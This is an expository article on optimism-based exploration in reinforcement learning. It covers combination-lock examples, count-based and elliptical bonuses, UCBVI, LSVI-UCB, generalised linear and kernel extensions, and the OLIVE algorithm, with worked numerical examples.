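# Optimism in exploration for reinforcement learning with non-linear function approximation, and why it is hard to implement

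## The exploration problem and the case for optimism

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment whose workings it does not know, receives numerical rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The agent learns only about the actions it takes, so it may never find a better action if it always repeats the best one found so far, but it gives up reward if it keeps trying new ones. The theory of exploration studies how an agent should choose what to try and how much experience it needs to act nearly as well as possible.

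The best-understood rule for exploration is optimism, which means acting as if the most favourable hypothesis still consistent with the data were true. In small or linear problems, it needs little data and little computation. With non-linear function classes, such as neural networks, it can still work with little data, but finding the optimistic choice becomes an intractable optimisation problem.

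### Episodes, values and backups

The standard model of the environment is the episodic Markov decision process, or MDP. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a horizon H (the number of steps in an episode), transition probabilities, rewards and a distribution over starting states. At each step the agent sees the current state x, picks an action a, receives a reward r(x,a) and moves to a new state x′ with probability T(x′|x,a). "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. They may change from step to step, though the formulas below leave the step index off T and r.

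A policy π is a rule that picks an action for each state and step, and its value is the average total reward it collects in an episode. Its Q-function, Qₕ(x,a), is the average total reward from step h to the end of the episode if the agent takes action a in state x and follows the policy afterwards. The Q-function of the best possible policy is written Q⋆. An agent that knew Q⋆ could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q⋆ value in the current state at each step.

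The Bellman backup turns a value function f for the next step into one for the current step:

(Bf)(x,a) = r(x,a) + Σ T(x′|x,a) · max f(x′,a′)

The sum runs over next states x′ and the maximum over next actions a′. The backup is the immediate reward plus the average, over next states, of the best value available there. The optimal values satisfy Q⋆ₕ = BQ⋆ₕ₊₁ and equal zero after the last step, so anyone who knows T and r can compute them backwards from the end of the episode. Learning is needed when T is unknown.

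Theorists measure success in two ways. Regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent used. Sample complexity is the number of episodes the agent needs to find a policy whose value is within a given error ε of the best. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) surveys "probably approximately correct" (PAC) results, which are sample complexity results that hold with a stated probability 1 − δ. A regret bound easily yields a sample complexity bound, because if the average gap over many episodes is small, a policy drawn at random from those the agent used is probably close to optimal.

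### Function approximation and what it assumes

A table of Q-values has one entry for every state and action, so it is impractically large when the state is a camera image. The agent must instead use function approximation, which means choosing its value function from a restricted class F, such as linear functions of some measurements or neural networks with a fixed architecture, so that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Any guarantee for this approach needs an assumption that links F to the environment.

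Realizability is the assumption that the function class contains the true function. Foster and Rakhlin distinguish versions for classes of environment models, value functions and policies. A model class that contains the true model yields a value function class that contains Q⋆, which yields a policy class that contains an optimal policy. The converses do not hold in general.

Bellman completeness is a stronger condition, which requires the backup of every function in F to lie in F as well. It matters because an algorithm learns values by taking a guess f for the next step, collecting transitions, and fitting a function of x and a to the targets r + max f(x′,a′), whose average is Bf. If Bf lies outside F, the best fit stays wrong however much data the agent gathers, and the error passes to the previous step. Enlarging the class can only help realizability, but it may break completeness, because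 the class must then also contain the backup of every added function. A bigger neural network may therefore fail the condition where a smaller one satisfied it. According to Steier, one can rarely check completeness in practice.

### The combination lock

The classic example of a hard exploration problem is a chain of states that works like a combination lock. In Foster and Rakhlin's version, each state has two actions. One moves the agent along the chain, and the other sends it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. The only reward is at the end of the chain, and the agent does not know which action is right in each state.

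Suppose the lock has 20 steps. An agent that picks its actions by coin flip opens it with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, per episode. After 100,000 episodes, it has about a 9 percent chance of having seen any reward. Each additional step halves the probability of opening the lock in a given episode.

Yet the problem is easy for an agent that records what each action led to. It can repeat the correct actions it has already found, then try an untested action in the next state. If that action leads to the dead end, the other one must be right. Each failure settles one state, so the agent opens the 20-step lock within 21 episodes. Coin flipping needs about a million because it ignores earlier failures.

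The same trouble affects ε-greedy exploration, a common default in which the agent takes a random action with small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018) trace the lock back to at least Koenig and Simmons (1993) and use it to show how ε-greedy exploration fails with Q-learning. This algorithm moves its estimate for each visited state and action towards the reward plus the best estimate at the next state. If all estimates start at zero, they stay there until the first success, so no action looks better than another. In their version, the lock takes up half of an H-step episode and has A actions per state, so the chance of success is at most A^(−H/2).

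Neural networks do not remove the difficulty. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) tested a noisy lock in which actions had the opposite effect one time in ten. PPO, a widely used method that improves a policy by small steps, never found reward on the longer locks. PPO with a bonus for unfamiliar observations did, after many episodes. Researchers still use such locks as benchmarks. *ReversedQ* (2026) runs a version with two locks, where the first gives a reward of 0.25 and the second 1.0, so an agent can settle for the smaller reward. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) gave agents built on language models eight attempts to guess a code of three distinct digits. There are 720 such codes, and one of the methods compared never received a reward and ended up acting at random.

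Keeping records helps only if the agent can recognise where it is. If the chain is replaced by a tree in which every sequence of 20 actions leads to its own final state, and only one of the 1,048,576 final states carries the reward, each failure rules out only the sequence that was tried. The agent must still guess, even if it has a class of models that contains the true one and each model can be described in 20 bits. Foster and Rakhlin present a general theorem of this kind, due to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, which shows that even with a realizable class of models and two actions, the regret of any algorithm can grow with the number of states or with 2ᴴ, whichever is smaller. Efficient exploration therefore needs structure in the environment as well as a good function class.

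### Optimism with a count-based bonus

In a table-sized problem the agent can visit every state and action often enough to keep a count of each. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, built on such counts an algorithm called UCBVI, short for upper confidence bound value iteration. Before each episode it estimates the transition probabilities by their observed frequencies T̂. It then works backwards from the last step, as one would in a known environment, but adds an exploration bonus b:

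Uₕ(x,a) = r(x,a) + Σ T̂(x′|x,a) · max Uₕ₊₁(x′,a′) + b(x,a)

The algorithm caps its optimistic value estimate, U, at H, the largest total reward possible in H steps when each reward is between 0 and 1. It gives untried actions that maximum value. During the episode, the agent takes the action with the highest U.

The bonus is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state x, so a hundred times as many visits reduce it to a tenth. The error in an average of N noisy observations typically shrinks at the same rate. On the combination lock, the untested action at the edge of the explored chain has a high value, and the backward calculation carries that value to the first state, so the agent heads for the edge from its first move. Random exploration doesn't direct the agent this way because it makes each choice separately.

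The size of the bonus matters a great deal in practice. In *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) lowered its simplest form from 7HL/√N to 2HL/√N, where L is the logarithm of 5HSAT/δ, with S states, A actions and T steps in total. For a 20-step lock with 22 states, 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the lowered bonus alone still exceeds the largest possible total reward until the agent has tried an action about 2,700 times. A refined bonus, which replaces the worst-case range H with the spread of values the agent has observed, does much better. On RiverSwim, a benchmark in which a swimmer must swim against a current to reach the larger reward, Drago and colleagues tightened this refined bonus and cut regret by a factor of 1.87.

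### Why optimism works

The argument for optimism has two parts. The first is that, with high probability, U is never below Q⋆. The proof is by backward induction, starting after the last step, where both functions are zero. The bonus is large enough to cover the error from using T̂ instead of T to average the optimal values. So if U is at least Q⋆ at step h + 1, its estimated backup falls below Q⋆ at step h by at most the bonus, and adding the bonus makes U at least Q⋆ at step h too.

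For the second part, let π be the policy that follows the highest U, and define the overestimate at step h as

eₕ(x,a) = Uₕ(x,a) − (BUₕ₊₁)(x,a),

the amount by which U exceeds its own true backup. The regret of the episode is V⋆ − Vπ, the value of the best policy minus the value of π. Since U is never too low, V⋆ is at most U₁(x₁,a₁), where x₁ is the starting state and a₁ the action π takes there. Now unfold U₁ one step at a time. It equals e₁, plus the first reward, plus the average of U₂ at the next state and the action π takes there. The same holds for U₂, and so on to the end of the episode. The rewards add up to Vπ, which leaves

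V⋆ − Vπ ≤ average of e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H along the path of π.

The regret of an episode is thus at most the total overestimate along the path the agent takes. If that total is small, the policy is nearly optimal. If it is large, the agent has just collected data where its estimates were worst, so the bonuses there shrink. Without optimism, the bound would also include errors along the best policy's path. The agent may never visit that path, so an underestimate there could persist forever.

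Adding up the bonuses shows how fast regret grows. A state-action pair visited n times contributes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n. When K episodes are spread over S·A pairs, the total for one step of the episode is at most 2√(SAK), apart from the other factors in the bonus. Regret therefore grows like √K, and regret per episode falls towards zero. Azar and colleagues refined this argument to get a bound that, for long enough runs, matches the lower bound for any algorithm up to logarithmic factors.

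Steier gives the optimal sample complexity as S·A·H³/ε² episodes, again up to logarithms, and credits the result to Zhang and colleagues. This is a worst-case figure for environments with random transitions. Without constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 1.4 million episodes for a 20-step lock at ε = 0.5, slightly more than blind guessing requires. For a 40-step lock, it gives about 21.5 million, compared with roughly 1.1 trillion for guessing.

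Optimism does not require estimating transition probabilities. Jin and colleagues added a count-based bonus to Q-learning, started its estimates at H instead of zero, and gave more weight to recent updates. Q-learning takes exponentially long on the lock with ε-greedy exploration, but with these changes its regret is within a factor of √H of the best possible.

The proof of the regret bound requires only that U₁, the estimate at the first step, is not too low, and this becomes important with larger function classes. UCBVI ensures this through local optimism, adding a bonus at every step. An algorithm can instead use global optimism, searching once over all value functions or models that fit the data at every time step and choosing the one with the highest predicted value at the start.

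### Data, computing time and oracles

In UCBVI, planning for each episode takes about as much computation as solving a known environment of the same size. With general function classes, the computing time can grow much faster than the number of samples needed. To tell good candidates from bad ones in a finite class of functions, an agent typically needs a number of samples proportional to the logarithm of the size of the class, since each observation can be evidence against many candidates at once. Checking the candidates one by one takes time proportional to the size itself. A class of 2¹⁰⁰ functions has a base-2 logarithm of 100 but more than 10³⁰ members. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, point out that neural networks with n neurons form a class whose size is exponential in n, which makes checking every function impractical.

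This difficulty already exists in supervised learning, where the task is to predict labels from examples. In the worst case, fitting a neural network is believed to be intractable, and yet people do it every day. Theorists who want to study exploration separately therefore assume an oracle, a subroutine that solves a stated optimisation or learning problem on request. The standard example is least-squares regression. Given pairs (x₁,y₁), …, (xₙ,yₙ), the oracle returns the function g in the class that minimises

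Σ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

For linear functions, a textbook formula gives the best fit exactly. For neural networks, gradient descent usually finds a good fit, but this isn't guaranteed. An exploration algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when each call to the oracle counts as a single step.

The value of such a result depends on the oracle. Practitioners can do regression. Other algorithms require solving min-max problems, in which one function minimises an error while another maximises it, and Golowich and colleagues note that these cause trouble in theory and in practice. The search behind global optimism is harder still, because it must maximise the predicted value over the version space, the set of hypotheses that the data have not yet ruled out, which can have a very irregular shape.

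### Linear, low-rank and block MDPs

Most of the theory concerns environments whose transition probabilities factor into two parts:

T(x′|x,a) = ⟨φ(x,a), μ(x′)⟩

Here φ(x,a) and μ(x′) are vectors of d numbers, and the angle brackets denote their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. There may be infinitely many states, but the current state and action affect the next state only through the d numbers in φ(x,a).

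In a linear MDP the agent has the features φ from the start and does not know μ. The average reward is linear in φ as well. Put the factorisation into the Bellman backup of any function f, and φ(x,a) comes out of the sum:

(Bf)(x,a) = ⟨φ(x,a), w + Σ μ(x′) · max f(x′,a′)⟩,

where w is the vector of reward weights. Every backup is thus linear in φ, even when f is not, so linear functions satisfy Bellman completeness automatically. A table-sized problem is the special case in which φ has one entry for each state and action. For general linear features a bonus that measures how little data the agent has in the direction φ(x,a), the elliptical bonus, takes the place of the count.

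A low-rank MDP has the same factorisation, but the agent must learn φ too. Mhammedi, Block and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs*, give it a class Φ of candidate features that contains the true one. The features can be any non-linear function of the state, such as the output of a neural network. This creates a circular problem, since good features require varied data, and collecting varied data requires features that show where to explore. (Terminology differs between authors: Foster and Rakhlin use "low-rank MDP" for the case with known features.)

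Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) named the block MDP in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*. A block MDP has a small number of hidden states, each of which produces many possible observations. No observation can come from two hidden states, so there is a perfect decoder, a function that maps every observation to the hidden state that produced it.

Suppose a robot with a camera can be in any of 25 rooms, facing one of four directions, which gives 100 hidden states. The robot sees only pictures, and because of changing light and sensor noise, it practically never sees the same one twice. There are about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible greyscale pictures of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades. Counting visits to pictures is useless because nearly every picture is new, so its bonus never shrinks. Counting visits to the 100 hidden states would work well, but the robot needs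 the decoder to do that. The block assumption fails if two rooms can produce exactly the same picture, because that picture doesn't reveal the robot's position.

Every block MDP is also a low-rank MDP. Let φ(x,a) list the probability of each hidden state at the next step, and let μ(x′) list the probability that each hidden state produces the observation x′. Their inner product is the transition probability, and d is the number of hidden states. Several algorithms for these models also need the reachability assumption that, for each hidden state, some policy reaches it with at least a fixed probability.

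If the agent had the decoder, it could ignore the pictures and treat the problem as tabular, as Krishnamurthy (2022) observes in *Lecture 12*. Learning the decoder would be an ordinary supervised problem if someone labelled each picture with its hidden state. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) states more precisely that when the hidden states are visible during training, a regression oracle is enough to learn an accurate decoder on the data that any exploratory policy collects. In the usual setting there are no labels, so the agent has to find a substitute in its pictures, actions and rewards.

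## Optimism in linear models, 2008 to 2020

An agent that starts with good features only has to learn how much weight to give each one, so it does not need a decoder. A short formula from linear bandits, the one-step case of a linear MDP, gives the agent's uncertainty about any action.

### Linear bandits and the confidence ellipsoid

In a linear bandit, each action has a known vector φ of d numbers, and its reward is ⟨φ, θ⟩ plus random noise, where θ is unknown to the agent. For example, a news site might choose which article to show a visitor, using a vector that describes the article and the visitor, and a reward of 1 for a click. The agent may have far more actions than it can try, but only the d numbers in θ are unknown, so each reward gives information about many actions.

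After n rounds with vectors φ₁, …, φₙ and rewards y₁, …, yₙ, the agent estimates θ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large coefficients:

Λ = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ,  θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ

Here I is the identity matrix, and φᵢφᵢᵀ is the d × d matrix of products of the entries of φᵢ. The covariance matrix Λ records how much data the agent has in each direction. Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback*, proposed an algorithm called ConfidenceBall, which keeps every θ that satisfies

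(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Λ (θ − θ̂) ≤ β².

This version space is an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow where the agent has much data and wide where it has little. In each round, the optimistic agent looks for the action and the θ in the ellipsoid that together give the highest predicted reward. For any one action, the highest prediction over the whole ellipsoid is

⟨φ, θ̂⟩ + β √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

The second term is the elliptical bonus. In a one-step problem, searching the version space (global optimism) is therefore equivalent to adding a bonus (local optimism).

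The radius β is hard to choose because an optimistic agent picks its actions in the light of earlier rewards, so its data are not independent samples. In 2011, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved that the ellipsoid contains the true θ in every round, with probability 1 − δ, if

β = R √(2 log(√(det Λ / det λI) / δ)) + S√λ,

where R bounds the size of the noise and S the length of θ. This radius grows roughly like √(d log n), and the regret after n rounds is of order d√n, up to logarithms. In their experiments, the new ellipsoids reduced regret by about an order of magnitude compared with ConfidenceBall.

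Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also pointed out that several earlier authors had overlooked the dependence between actions and past data. One of their examples was *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), which introduced the algorithm LinUCB. LinUCB's bonus has the same form, but its confidence interval assumes independent data. On a log of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, LinUCB still earned 12.5 percent more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the features. Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, later studied an efficient algorithm of this kind with a finite number of actions. They proved a regret bound of order √(dn), which matches the lower bound up to logarithms.

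With a few dozen articles, the agent can evaluate the formula for each and choose the highest. With a very large or infinite set of actions, finding the highest value can be hard even in this simple model. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) describes choosing the action and θ together as NP-hard in general, and credits the observation to Dani and colleagues. The agent can make this choice less often by recomputing its optimistic θ only when the determinant of Λ has grown by a constant factor, which happens about log n times in n rounds. In one experiment, this took about 350 times less computation and gave similar regret.

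### What the elliptical bonus measures

A two-dimensional example shows how the bonus differs from a count. Suppose λ = 1 and the agent has tried an action with features (1, 0) 99 times and nothing else. Then Λ is the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, and the bonus for an action with features (φ₁, φ₂) is

β √(φ₁²/100 + φ₂²/1).

| Features | Bonus | Effective number of samples | Bonus after trying (0.6, 0.8) once |
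|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10β | 100 | 0.10β |
| (0, 1) | 1.00β | 1 | 0.78β |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80β | 1.55 | 0.63β |

The third column is 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), the number of samples n at which a count-based bonus β/√n would equal the action's bonus. The agent has no data in the direction (0, 1), so the single "sample" there comes from the penalty λ. The mixed action (0.6, 0.8) gets a large bonus because most of its length lies in this unexplored direction.

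The last column shows how the agent generalises. Trying the mixed action once also lowers the bonus for (0, 1), even though the agent has never tried that action and a count for it would still be zero.

The agent's choice depends on the predicted reward as well as the bonus. If β = 1 and the estimated weights are 0.5 and 0.2, the predicted rewards for the three actions are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.46, and the optimistic values are 0.6, 1.2 and 1.26. The agent picks the mixed action, which has neither the highest predicted reward nor the largest bonus.

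The total uncertainty the agent can meet is limited. Each time it takes an action, the determinant of Λ grows by the factor 1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. In the example, it rises from 100 to 164.36 when the agent tries the mixed action. But if no feature vector is longer than 1, the determinant can grow only polynomially with the number of rounds. This yields a bound on the sum of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ over n rounds:

Σ φᵀΛ⁻¹φ ≤ 2d ln(1 + n/d)

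With d = 10 and 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side is about 138. The average of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is then at most about 0.12, regardless of how many actions there are or which ones the agent takes. This bound serves the same purpose as the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n in the tabular case.

### LSVI-UCB step by step

With longer episodes, an action also affects which states the agent sees next. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) note that naively adapting bandit algorithms to this setting gives regret exponential in H. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), avoids this by working backwards through the episode, as UCBVI does. It was the first algorithm for linear MDPs to achieve polynomial running time and sample complexity without a simulator or further assumptions.

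Before each episode, the algorithm goes through the time steps from h = H down to h = 1 and does the following at each one:

1. It computes the covariance matrix Λₕ = λI + Σ φφᵀ from the states and actions at step h of all earlier episodes.
2. For each earlier episode, it forms the target y = r + max Qₕ₊₁(x′,a′), where x′ is the state that followed and Qₕ₊₁ is the optimistic estimate it has just computed for the next step. After the last step, this estimate is zero.
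3. It fits the targets by ridge regression, which gives the weights wₕ = Λₕ⁻¹ Σ φy.
4. It adds the elliptical bonus and clips the result at H:

Qₕ(x,a) = min{ ⟨wₕ, φ(x,a)⟩ + β √(φ(x,a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(x,a)), H }

During the episode, the agent follows the greedy policy, taking the action with the highest Qₕ in the current state. It stores wₕ and Λₕ and computes Qₕ for each state it visits, so it never has to list all the states.

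In a tabular problem, φ(x,a) has a 1 in the entry for that state and action and zeros elsewhere. Then Λₕ is diagonal, each diagonal entry is a visit count N plus λ, and the bonus becomes β/√(N + λ), which is essentially the count-based bonus of UCBVI.

The theorem sets λ = 1 and β = c·dH√ι, where ι = log(2dT/p), T = KH is the total number of steps in K episodes, and p is the allowed probability of failure. It guarantees that a suitable constant c exists but gives no value for it, so anyone who runs the algorithm has to tune β.

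### Why a non-linear bonus does no harm

The optimistic estimate Qₕ₊₁ is nonlinear in the features because it contains a square root and a cap, and the target also takes a maximum over actions. Fitting a linear function to such targets would normally leave an error that no amount of data removes.

In a linear MDP this error is zero, because the backup of any function is linear in φ(x,a), even when the function itself is not. The bonus inside Qₕ₊₁ changes the weights of the backup but not its linear form, so the regression only has to average out noise.

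The whole algorithm depends on this property. Because the target is linear, the best fit has a closed-form solution. Because the remaining error is that of a linear regression, the bandit analysis bounds it in closed form too. With high probability, for every state and action,

|⟨wₕ, φ(x,a)⟩ − (BQₕ₊₁)(x,a)| ≤ β √(φ(x,a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(x,a)).

With the bonus added, the estimate is therefore at least BQₕ₊₁ unless it is capped at H, which no true value exceeds. By the same backward induction as for UCBVI, this local optimism ensures that Qₕ is never below Q⋆. The overestimate eₕ is at most twice the bonus, so the regret of an episode is at most twice the expected sum of the bonuses along the agent's path.

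The non-linear bonus does make the algorithm less statistically efficient. The algorithm computes Qₕ₊₁ from the same episodes that supply the regression data, so the noise in the targets is not independent of the function that defines them. Jin and colleagues handle this by proving the error bound for every function that Qₕ₊₁ could be. The d weights in w and the d² entries of Λ determine each such function, so the logarithm of the number of distinguishable functions is of order d². As a result, β must grow like d, whereas √d is enough in a bandit.

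The agent also never learns the transition probabilities in full. The vector μ(x′) can differ for every state x′, so with infinitely many states no finite amount of data determines all of these vectors. The regression only has to estimate the averages of the value functions that the algorithm uses.

### How restrictive the linear assumption is

The linear structure restricts the environment more than it may appear to. Suppose one action drives a robot to the left wall, another drives it to the right wall, and a third has features halfway between theirs. Because the transition probabilities are linear in φ, the third action must take the robot to each wall with probability one half, and cannot take it to the middle of the room.

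Jin and colleagues observe that their proof doesn't need fully linear transitions. It only needs the average next-state value to be linear in φ for the value functions that LSVI-UCB can produce. But they also show that the assumption is hard to relax in general. Suppose there are finitely many states, each with at least two actions whose features differ. If the backup that follows a fixed policy, instead of the best action, turns linear functions into linear functions for every policy, then the transitions must be linear in φ.

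Linear Bellman completeness is a natural weaker condition, which requires only that the usual Bellman backup of a *linear* function be linear. The exploration bonus is generally not linear, so the backup of a value function that includes it need not be linear either. Linear regression is then no longer justified, as Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026) note in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*.

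The guarantee for LSVI-UCB allows only small departures from linearity. If the true transitions and rewards are within ζ of linear ones, a larger β gives a policy whose error is at most the target ε plus a term of order ζdH². With d = 10, H = 20 and ζ = 0.01, the extra term is 40, before constants and logarithms, while the largest possible total reward is 20. The guarantee is informative only when ζ is well below 1/(dH), which is 0.005 in this example.

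### Regret and running time

Adding up the bonuses gives the regret bound. At each of the H steps, the bonuses over K episodes sum to at most β√(2dK ln(1 + K/d)). Since β is of order dH, the total over all steps is of order d^(3/2)·H²·√K, up to logarithms. Jin and colleagues write the same bound as √(d³H³T), where T = HK. It doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

The running time is of order d²AKT, where A is the number of actions. Since T = KH, this grows with the square of the number of episodes. Computing the targets takes most of the time, because Qₕ₊₁ changes after every episode and the algorithm must again find the best action at every next state it has recorded.

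These guarantees are polynomial, but the numbers can still be large. Even the worst agent has regret of at most HK. With d = 10, H = 20 and four actions, the bound drops below HK only after about d³H² = 400,000 episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. By then the algorithm has performed about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, which takes a day and a half at ten billion per second.

Later papers proved smaller regret bounds. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) shows that LSVI-UCB has expected regret of order d³H⁵/gap times log T when the best action in each state is better than the others by at least a fixed gap. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) presents LSVI-UCB++, which gives more weight to targets with low estimated variance and updates its value function rarely. Its regret is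 of order d√(H³K), which is smaller than the original LSVI-UCB bound by a factor of √(dH) and matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. LSVI-UCB++ is still computationally efficient, so in linear MDPs an agent doesn't have to give up sample efficiency to save computation.

### Generalised linear models

The first extensions of LSVI-UCB kept the algorithm and changed the function class. *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019) models the Q-function as f(⟨φ(x,a), θ⟩), where f is a known link function. A typical example is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The algorithm differs from LSVI-UCB only in the link function and a slightly different form of regression, and it uses the same kind of elliptical bonus.

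Its analysis makes no direct assumption about the transitions. Instead, it assumes *optimistic closure*, which applies to every function of the form

min{ 1, f(⟨φ(x,a), θ⟩) + γ √(φ(x,a)ᵀAφ(x,a)) },

where γ and the matrix A range over bounded sets and the total reward of an episode is at most 1. These are the optimistic estimates the algorithm might produce. The backup of each one must again have the form f(⟨φ, θ′⟩) for some θ′. In other words, the class must contain the backups of functions that already include a bonus, which is exactly what a linear MDP provides automatically.

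Optimistic closure is strictly weaker than the linear MDP assumption. Wang and colleagues prove this with a two-step environment that resembles the robot example. Its features at the first step lie on a line between two extremes, and a state–action pair a fraction α of the way along the line always leads to a state with features αv, where v is a fixed short vector. In a linear MDP, the pair would have to lead randomly to one of the two extreme outcomes, so this environment is not a linear MDP. It still satisfies closure when f(z) = z, because the linear prediction and the bonus at αv are both α times their values at v, which makes the backup linear in α.

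The regret is of order H√(d³K), which essentially matches that of LSVI-UCB once the rewards are on the same scale. The bound also includes a factor equal to the ratio of the link's steepest slope to its shallowest. For the logistic curve with z between −1 and 1, this ratio is about 1.3. If the curve is ten times as steep, so that its ends are almost flat, the ratio rises to about 5,500. Where the link is flat, very different parameters give nearly the same prediction, so θ is hard to estimate from data. The theorem excludes links with a completely flat section, such as the rectifier used in many neural networks, which is zero for all negative inputs.

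A non-linear link also weakens the computational guarantee, because the least-squares problem may be non-convex and gradient descent may then stop at a solution that isn't the best. Wang and colleagues consider the method easy to implement with standard software, but the regret bound relies on the algorithm finding the minimiser. They also call optimistic closure "still quite strong", and it is hard to see how to verify it for a real environment.

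### Kernels and very wide networks

*On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended LSVI-UCB to feature vectors with infinitely many entries. It used a kernel, a function that takes two state–action pairs and returns the inner product of their feature vectors as a measure of similarity. Ridge regression and the elliptical bonus can both be rewritten in terms of these inner products, so the agent works with a matrix of similarities between its past observations and never computes the vectors.

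The regret bound of LSVI-UCB is infinite when d is. Yang and colleagues replace d with an effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data can noticeably change the predictions. The effective dimension depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure the importance of each direction, fall towards zero. If only γ of them are non-zero, the regret bound is of order H²√(γ³K), as in a linear MDP with γ features. If they fall exponentially, the bound grows only by logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many directions. If they fall polynomially, the bound grows faster than √K. The optimism argument also requires backups of the optimistic estimates to lie in the kernel's function class, which restricts the transitions much as a linear MDP does.

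The same paper covers neural networks with one hidden layer and far more neurons than there are episodes. When so many neurons share the work, each weight has to move only slightly from its random starting value to fit the data. A first-order approximation then describes the network well:

f(z; W) ≈ ⟨∇f(z; W₀), W − W₀⟩

Here z is a state–action pair, W₀ and W are the starting and trained weights, and ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. Yang and colleagues choose W₀ so that the untrained network outputs zero, which removes the constant term. The expression is linear in W, and the gradient at W₀ acts as a known feature vector. The elliptical bonus uses this gradient in place of φ.

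The approximation adds an error of order m^(−1/12) to the regret bound, where m is proportional to the number of neurons, so halving the error takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as many neurons. More importantly, the features ∇f(z; W₀) depend only on the random starting weights, and training, to a good approximation, changes only the coefficients on these features. The network therefore behaves like a kernel method whose kernel is fixed before the agent collects any data.

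For the robot with the camera, the similarity between two pictures therefore depends on how an untrained network responds to them, not on whether they show the same room. A network of ordinary size can learn to respond alike to all pictures of one room, which is the kind of feature learning a block MDP requires. But its weights then move far from W₀, and the linear approximation behind the guarantee fails. The covariance matrix also becomes outdated, because the agent built it from features the network no longer uses. Later algorithms nevertheless apply elliptical bonuses to features they learn from data.

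## Optimism over general function classes, 2016 to 2021

An exploration bonus can show where data are scarce only if the agent has suitable features. An agent that must learn its features can use global optimism instead of a bonus. The agent starts with a large class of candidate value functions, discards those that its data contradict, and follows the remaining candidate that predicts the most reward. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) proved in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* that this method needs few episodes in many kinds of environment, including block MDPs and low-rank MDPs with unknown features. However, their algorithm has to examine the candidates one by one, and two years later most of the same team showed that its central search problem is NP-hard.

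### OLIVE

The algorithm, OLIVE (Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination), takes a finite class F of N candidate functions, one of which is Q⋆. Each candidate f has a greedy policy π_f and a predicted value V_f, which is the average of f at the start of an episode when π_f chooses the action. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1.

OLIVE tests whether a candidate is consistent with itself from one step to the next. The average Bellman error of f at step h under a policy π is

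Eₕ(f, π) = average of fₕ(x,a) − r − max fₕ₊₁(x′,a′),

where the agent follows π for the first h − 1 steps and then takes f's greedy action a. For Q⋆ this error is zero at every step and under every policy. The agent can estimate the average even if it never sees the same picture twice, whereas it could not estimate the error at a single picture.

Each round of OLIVE has five steps:

1. Among the surviving candidates, choose the f with the highest predicted value.
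2. Run π_f for a batch of episodes and estimate Eₕ(f, π_f) at every step h. If these errors add up to at most 5ε/8, stop and return π_f.
3. Otherwise, pick a step h at which the error is at least 5ε/(8H).
4. Run π_f for a new batch of episodes, but take a random action at step h.
5. Use this batch to estimate Eₕ(g, π_f) for every surviving candidate g, and discard each g whose error is not close to zero.

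Because the action is random, OLIVE can test all the candidates with one batch of episodes. For each candidate g, it uses the episodes in which the random action matched g's greedy action, and multiplies their contribution by the number of actions A to make up for the episodes it leaves out.

The stopping rule works because of an identity that holds for any function f:

V_f − V(π_f) = E₁(f, π_f) + … + E_H(f, π_f),

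where V(π_f) is the reward that π_f actually collects on average. It follows from unfolding the value one step at a time, as in the analysis of UCBVI. OLIVE never discards Q⋆, so the most optimistic survivor predicts at least the optimal value. If its errors are small, its policy really does collect about as much as it predicts.

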